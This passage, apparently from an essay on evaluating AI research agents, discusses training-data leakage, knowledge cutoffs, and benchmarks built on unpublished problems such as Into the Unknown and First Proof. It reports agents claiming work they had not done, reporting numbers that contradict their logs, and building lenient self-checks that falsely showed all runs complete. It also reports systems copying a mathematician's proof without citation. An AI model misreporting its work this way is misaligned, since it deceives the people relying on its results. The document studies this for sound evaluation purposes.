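| 31 December 2024 | Can't remember the paper but can find it | May remember the paper and can find it |

With the earlier filter, only GPT-4o has to come up with its own method. If Claude scored higher, it might be better at research, or it might have been trained on the paper. Its training data would include only about a month of text from after the paper appeared, so it may well have learned nothing about the method, but the score alone can't rule this out or confirm it. A model with a 2026 cutoff would be much more likely to have learned the method, both from the paper and from later work that cites it.

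Moving the filter doesn't help. Ma and colleagues accept a question for a given model only if

*κ* ≤ *χ* < *τ*

where *κ* is the model's knowledge cutoff, *χ* the date of the filter and *τ* the date the answer became known. For GPT-4o, 22 October 2024 satisfies both conditions. For Claude, the filter would have to be no earlier than November 2024 and also earlier than 23 October 2024, which is impossible. The designer has to leave out either the model or the paper.

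The rule also depends on accurate cutoffs. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, after its stated cutoff. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. Later facts can also come from the standing instructions a company gives its model. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The model's release date is a safer limit, because the weights of a released version normally don't change. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came out before the replay paper, so it can't have been trained on that paper.

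Even a vague memory can inflate a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work this out for forecasts. Let *p* be the forecast the model would make honestly, *y* the outcome, and *w* a number from 0 to 1 for how far memory pulls the forecast towards the outcome. The actual forecast is (1 − *w*)*p* + *wy*, so the error shrinks from *p* − *y* to (1 − *w*)(*p* − *y*). The squared error then falls by a fraction

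1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*)

Under squared error, a model whose prediction is pulled halfway toward the correct answer gets 75% of the benefit of knowing that answer outright. Research tasks don't use squared error, so the figure doesn't apply to them directly, but a half-remembered method could also save an agent many failed experiments.

A tester cannot measure the effect of memorised answers simply by comparing scores before and after a model's cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events that were settled after each model's cutoff, and split the events into an earlier and a later half. Four of the models did significantly better on the earlier half. An auditor would normally take this as a sign of memorised answers, but no model could have memorised any of these outcomes. More likely, a model knows more about the months close to its cutoff and so predicts them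 better.

One solution is to add a second model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the first model's error is 0.06 higher on events after its cutoff than on events before it, and the second model's error rises by 0.04 between the same groups. Memory then accounts for about 0.02 of the first model's advantage on the earlier events, assuming both models' forecasts would worsen by the same amount without memory of the outcomes. This comparison requires many similar tasks on both sides of the cutoff. Forecasting benchmarks have hundreds of questions, but ResearchGym has five papers and PaperBench has 20.

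## Open-web tasks whose answers have not been published

Designers need date filters and stored copies only because somebody has already published the answer. A novel task has no public solution, so the agent can use the live web as a researcher would, to read last month's papers, reuse public code and look up documentation.

Such a task also simplifies the comparison of closed-book, clean-corpus and live-web scores. With no solution to leak, the gap between the live-web score *W* and the closed-book score *C* comes from legitimate material alone:

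*W* − *C* ≈ the value of legitimate reading and reuse

A tester needs two conditions instead of three and doesn't have to build a corpus. But it is hard to find questions that are worth answering, have no public answer, and can still be graded.

### Follow-up papers with no reference answer

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers. They recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed follow-ups to their own work that could lead to a publishable paper and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The resulting 15 tasks cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

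For each task, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a detailed task description. It could use the internet freely because the scientists knew of no published answer. There was no time limit. When an agent stopped, the testers restarted it to check its own work, for up to five rounds. Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks, and the 135 submissions took an average of about 14 hours each.

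These tasks have no reference answer, so submissions are graded against conditions that the scientists set in advance. Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' notes into task descriptions and marking schemes, which the scientists then corrected. The conditions cover integrity, such as whether every number in the paper matches a log; completeness, such as whether the agent saved a dated plan before running its tests; and scientific success. On one materials task, the top mark requires a new way of describing an atom's surroundings that matches the old method's accuracy on energy with at most half the training data. The agent sees all the conditions before it starts. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and an item counted as passed if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

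No submission met every condition, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. The last column of the table shows how many submissions failed the literature or originality requirements.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Passed integrity check, of 15 | Failed on literature or originality, of 15 |
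|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 10 |

The overall score is zero in large part because an agent must pass every item. If an agent passes each of *n* items independently with probability *p*, it passes all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. With 40 items, that is about 0.1% for *p* = 84% and 45% for *p* = 98%. Real items aren't independent, but requiring all of them will still fail nearly everything. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items on scientific success, GPT-6 Astra passed 4 of the 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6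 Sol passed 3 each.

It is also unknown whether all the conditions can be met. One task asks for a method of training chemistry models that cuts the number of certain compute-intensive calculations at least fivefold without losing accuracy, and such a method may not exist. When a task is built from a published paper, the paper's result shows that success is possible. Some of the 83 submissions that missed the scientists' targets may therefore have faced targets that no researcher could meet. An impossible target would not excuse the integrity failures, since an agent can always report honestly that it fell short.

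### What the literature requirement measures

The three agents with open weights (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM) failed the requirements on literature or originality in 34 of 45 submissions, compared with 29 of 90 for the proprietary agents. This gap may not mean that open-weight agents are worse at using earlier work, because the marking items concern the finished paper. For the materials task, one item covers whether published literature supports the motivation for the new method, and another covers how substantively the paper engages with that literature. An agent could satisfy both from memory, without opening a web page. The count also combines literature with originality, so some failures may be unrelated to reading.

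The split between open and proprietary agents also largely matches their general ability, since the agents that did well on literature mostly did well on everything else. Claude Opus 4.8, the weakest proprietary agent on the scientific items, had 10 of the 29 proprietary failures, as many as GLM-5.3 had.

A paper can also cite earlier work without having used it. The scientist behind the materials task complained that one agent's paper summarised earlier methods without explaining how they had motivated the new one. The automated grader had given the same paper full credit on both literature items because the paper compared its method with several competing ones. Lee and colleagues accept that an expert has to judge the difference between citing work and using it, which a test of literature use would need to detect.

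Some task descriptions name relevant papers, which leaves the agent much less searching to do. One quantum computing task lists two papers as natural starting points. The first has a better mathematical procedure but no complete circuit to run it on, and the second has an interesting test problem but no full numerical implementation. The agent is supposed to combine the procedure, and optionally the test problem, with the circuit design from the original paper. The NanoGPT speedrunners also combined other people's ideas, but in this task a scientist has already picked the papers.

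Lee and colleagues also studied how agents checked their work, persisted and cut corners, but not how they searched. They found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of 64 submissions. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four mathematical kernels at two resolutions but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completeness checker from the same schedule, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs done. More reading wouldn't have prevented that mistake. The 64 submissions come from seven of the nine agents and exclude GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best scores on the scientific items.

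The experiment has no closed-book condition, so it provides *W* but not *C*. Adding one would be simple, and the share of items passed could show a difference even if no submission passed outright. But the difference might be small because the agent already has the main paper, the code and the data. Lee and colleagues supplied these partly to separate the ability to pursue a new direction from the ability to rebuild existing work.

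Only three of the 15 tasks are classed as scientific machine learning, though several others involve fitting models to chemical or physical data. None is about training language models, but the same design could work there. Lee and colleagues mention a smaller study by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and others in which agents attempted the research from two unpublished AI papers and the papers' authors graded the attempts.

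### Whether the answer is really missing

The case for leaving the web open depends on how well the ten scientists knew the literature. Eight of the 15 original papers date from 2024 or earlier, and the three most cited had between 282 and 428 citations. An author is unlikely to have read every paper that cites their work, and somebody may have pursued the same direction without citing it. The risk of missing a published answer is much lower for the other seven papers, which date from 2026 and had at most six citations each.

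If agents did better on the older group, published follow-ups might be helping them. Or the models might simply know more about established topics, so a tester would still have to check the logs for papers close to the assigned direction.

Sometimes the research direction for a task is already public. One of the 2026 papers, on simulating plasma waves with a quantum chip, suggests adding a particular kind of interaction to model more complicated effects, and the follow-up task is to do that. This isn't a leak, because the task gives the agent the direction anyway, but any physicist who reads the paper could also follow the suggestion and publish the result.

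### Solved problems that nobody has published

Mathematicians often solve a problem months before they publish the proof. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses this delay to get problems whose solutions are known but not public. In February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) set ten questions from its authors' own research and posted encrypted answers online. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the answers came out. The organisers set no rules on how people should use AI and did not grade the results.

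Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a much stricter version in *First Proof Second Batch*. The contributors supplied ten problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in any public forum. The team ran four AI systems itself, giving each 24 hours and enough internet access to fetch papers. Thirty referees graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was correct or needed only minor repairs. One proof, about an equation with random noise, took a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

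*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics". The solutions were novel in that nobody had posted them, but the methods could be very close to published ones. The second problem came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he asked for a similar result about a different class of surfaces, so that no system could just quote his theorem. A system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it and adapt its argument to the new surfaces.

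Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. Several solutions borrowed his phrasing, in places line by line, and reused his letter labels without citing the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism. The borrowing shows that the systems had his text, either from a search or from training. For a test of literature use, it would be important to know which.

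On another problem, most of the difficulty was knowing the field. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked when a weighted sum of random coin flips is likely enough to reach its average. They regarded noticing a link to a conjecture almost 40 years old as their main contribution, and spotting that link takes broad knowledge. The AI systems came up with a different argument. Even when a solution is unpublished, an agent can therefore take a different route from the contributor's, and graders have to be able to recognise it.

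The organisers tried to exclude problems that depended too much on existing papers. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each. This eliminated two problems. A model reduced one directly to a known result, and for the other it found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. Excluding such problems makes sense in a test of proving ability, but they are also the ones on which a good literature search makes the most difference. Rejecting tasks that public tools could solve had a similar effect in OWE-Bench. Schwartz's problem survived the screening only because the models didn't make the connection in the time they had.

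### Open problems with old answers

A problem can also stay on a list of open questions because nobody has noticed the paper that answers it. In early 2026, Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to go through about 700 problems listed as open in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The researchers reported progress on 13, but for eight of these they had found an existing solution in the literature. The other five solutions appeared to be new. A benchmark that only counted settled problems would have scored all 13 the same.

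The same risk applies to any large collection of unsolved problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on a random sample from OpenConjecture, a collection of open conjectures by human mathematicians. Collecting existing conjectures takes much less work than having experts write new tasks, but someone still has to check whether each conjecture is open.

People disagree about whether finding an old answer shows research skill, but there is a good case that it does. A proof from 1975 settles whether a conjecture is true just as well as a new one, and a researcher who overlooks it may spend months proving a known result. The old paper may use different terms or prove a more general result, so recognising that it answers the question can take real understanding. Agents are also far from perfect at finding such answers, as the low scores on INSPIRE show.

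The opposing view is that finding an answer shows little about whether an agent can produce one. The supply of forgotten solutions is limited, and an agent that relies on them cannot help with problems that nobody has solved. Schwartz's estimate supports both sides. He thought that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve his First Proof problem fairly quickly, whereas someone without it might work for years. So finding the right paper can save years of work, and a system's success with the paper reveals little about what it could do without it.

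The best solution is to report successful literature searches and discoveries separately. An agent that finds an old proof, cites it and explains why it answers the question should get credit for a literature search. If it presents the proof as its own, that should not count as a discovery, even if the agent learned the proof in training and cannot tell where it came from. To tell the two apart, somebody who knows the field needs to search the literature carefully after the run.

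### Live competitions

Live competitions are another source of unanswered questions in machine learning. Sculley and colleagues define an AI competition as a task with an objective scoring rule that independent teams attempt in parallel for a limited time. When a competition launches, nobody has a winning entry to publish. Scoring also takes little work, because a program can compare each entry with hidden test data, so the organisers don't need a panel of experts to read papers.

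Human competitors also make the results easier to interpret, because they work on the same problem in the same weeks, with access to the same papers and code. If an agent beats them, the reason can't be that it had a later version of the web. This comparison is fairer than testing an agent on an old problem against people who worked on it years earlier.

If a standard recipe suits a new dataset, a high rank may show engineering skill more than original research. Competitors can also exploit shortcuts in the data even when no solution has been published. In a competition to detect artificial signals in radio telescope recordings, the organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer and left the timestamps in place, so competitors could predict the answers from the file dates. In another competition, on how fast AI programs run, the organisers shuffled two sets of data with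 the same random seed, and teams improved their scores by applying the order of one set to the other.

Competitors may also publish code while the contest is still running. On the NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Code built its best solution partly from another contestant's public code. The rules of an open contest may well allow this, and people do it too, but it makes an agent's result depend on when it enters, because an agent that starts in the last week has more good work to copy than one that starts on the first day. To measure what the agent added, a tester could compare its entry with the best public code available when it started.

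The protection ends with the competition, because winners often publish their methods afterward. The problems in MLRC-BENCH came from such competitions, so an agent that attempts them now can look for the winning entries online.

### What it costs to use unpublished answers

These tasks take a great deal of expert time. The noisy equation in First Proof took its contributors four to five weeks to solve, and a problem about lattices took two mathematicians four to five months. The contributors wanted to solve these problems anyway, but they also had to write up the proofs, have them refereed and keep them private. Most of the grading happened at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The resulting test has only ten problems. If they are treated as a random sample of similar problems, seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

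Automated grading is cheaper, but it is hard to check when there is no correct answer. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to list the faults in three AI-written papers for each original. The marking schemes covered all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and the automated grader agreed with every one. This suggests that the grader doesn't miss such faults. It doesn't show whether the grader is too harsh, because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms rather than the grader's. On broader questions of quality and impact, the marking schemes covered 75% of the criticisms, and the grader agreed with 64% of those.

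GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the top-scoring agent. The three papers that each scientist read came from other agents, so the check can't show whether GPT-6 Astra's grades favour its own work. Lee and colleagues had also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a grader, but it was less consistent. It gave 58% of submissions the same overall grade all four times, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra.

These tasks stop being a fair test on the open web once their solutions or records of earlier attempts are published. First Proof released its problems, proofs and the systems' logs on 10 June 2026 and planned a third batch for August to October. Lee and colleagues have released their tasks with the agents' full working records. An agent that later attempts one of these follow-ups with open web access could read how nine others approached it and where they failed. A fair comparison would need a stored copy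 of the web from before the release, as with OWE-Bench, and a model that hadn't trained on the records.

Running a test can expose unpublished problems, because the tester has to send them to a company's model. The First Proof contributors reduced this risk by screening their problems only on models available through a service that promised not to keep the data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems in the test, wasn't available on those terms, so nobody could check beforehand whether it would solve the problems easily.
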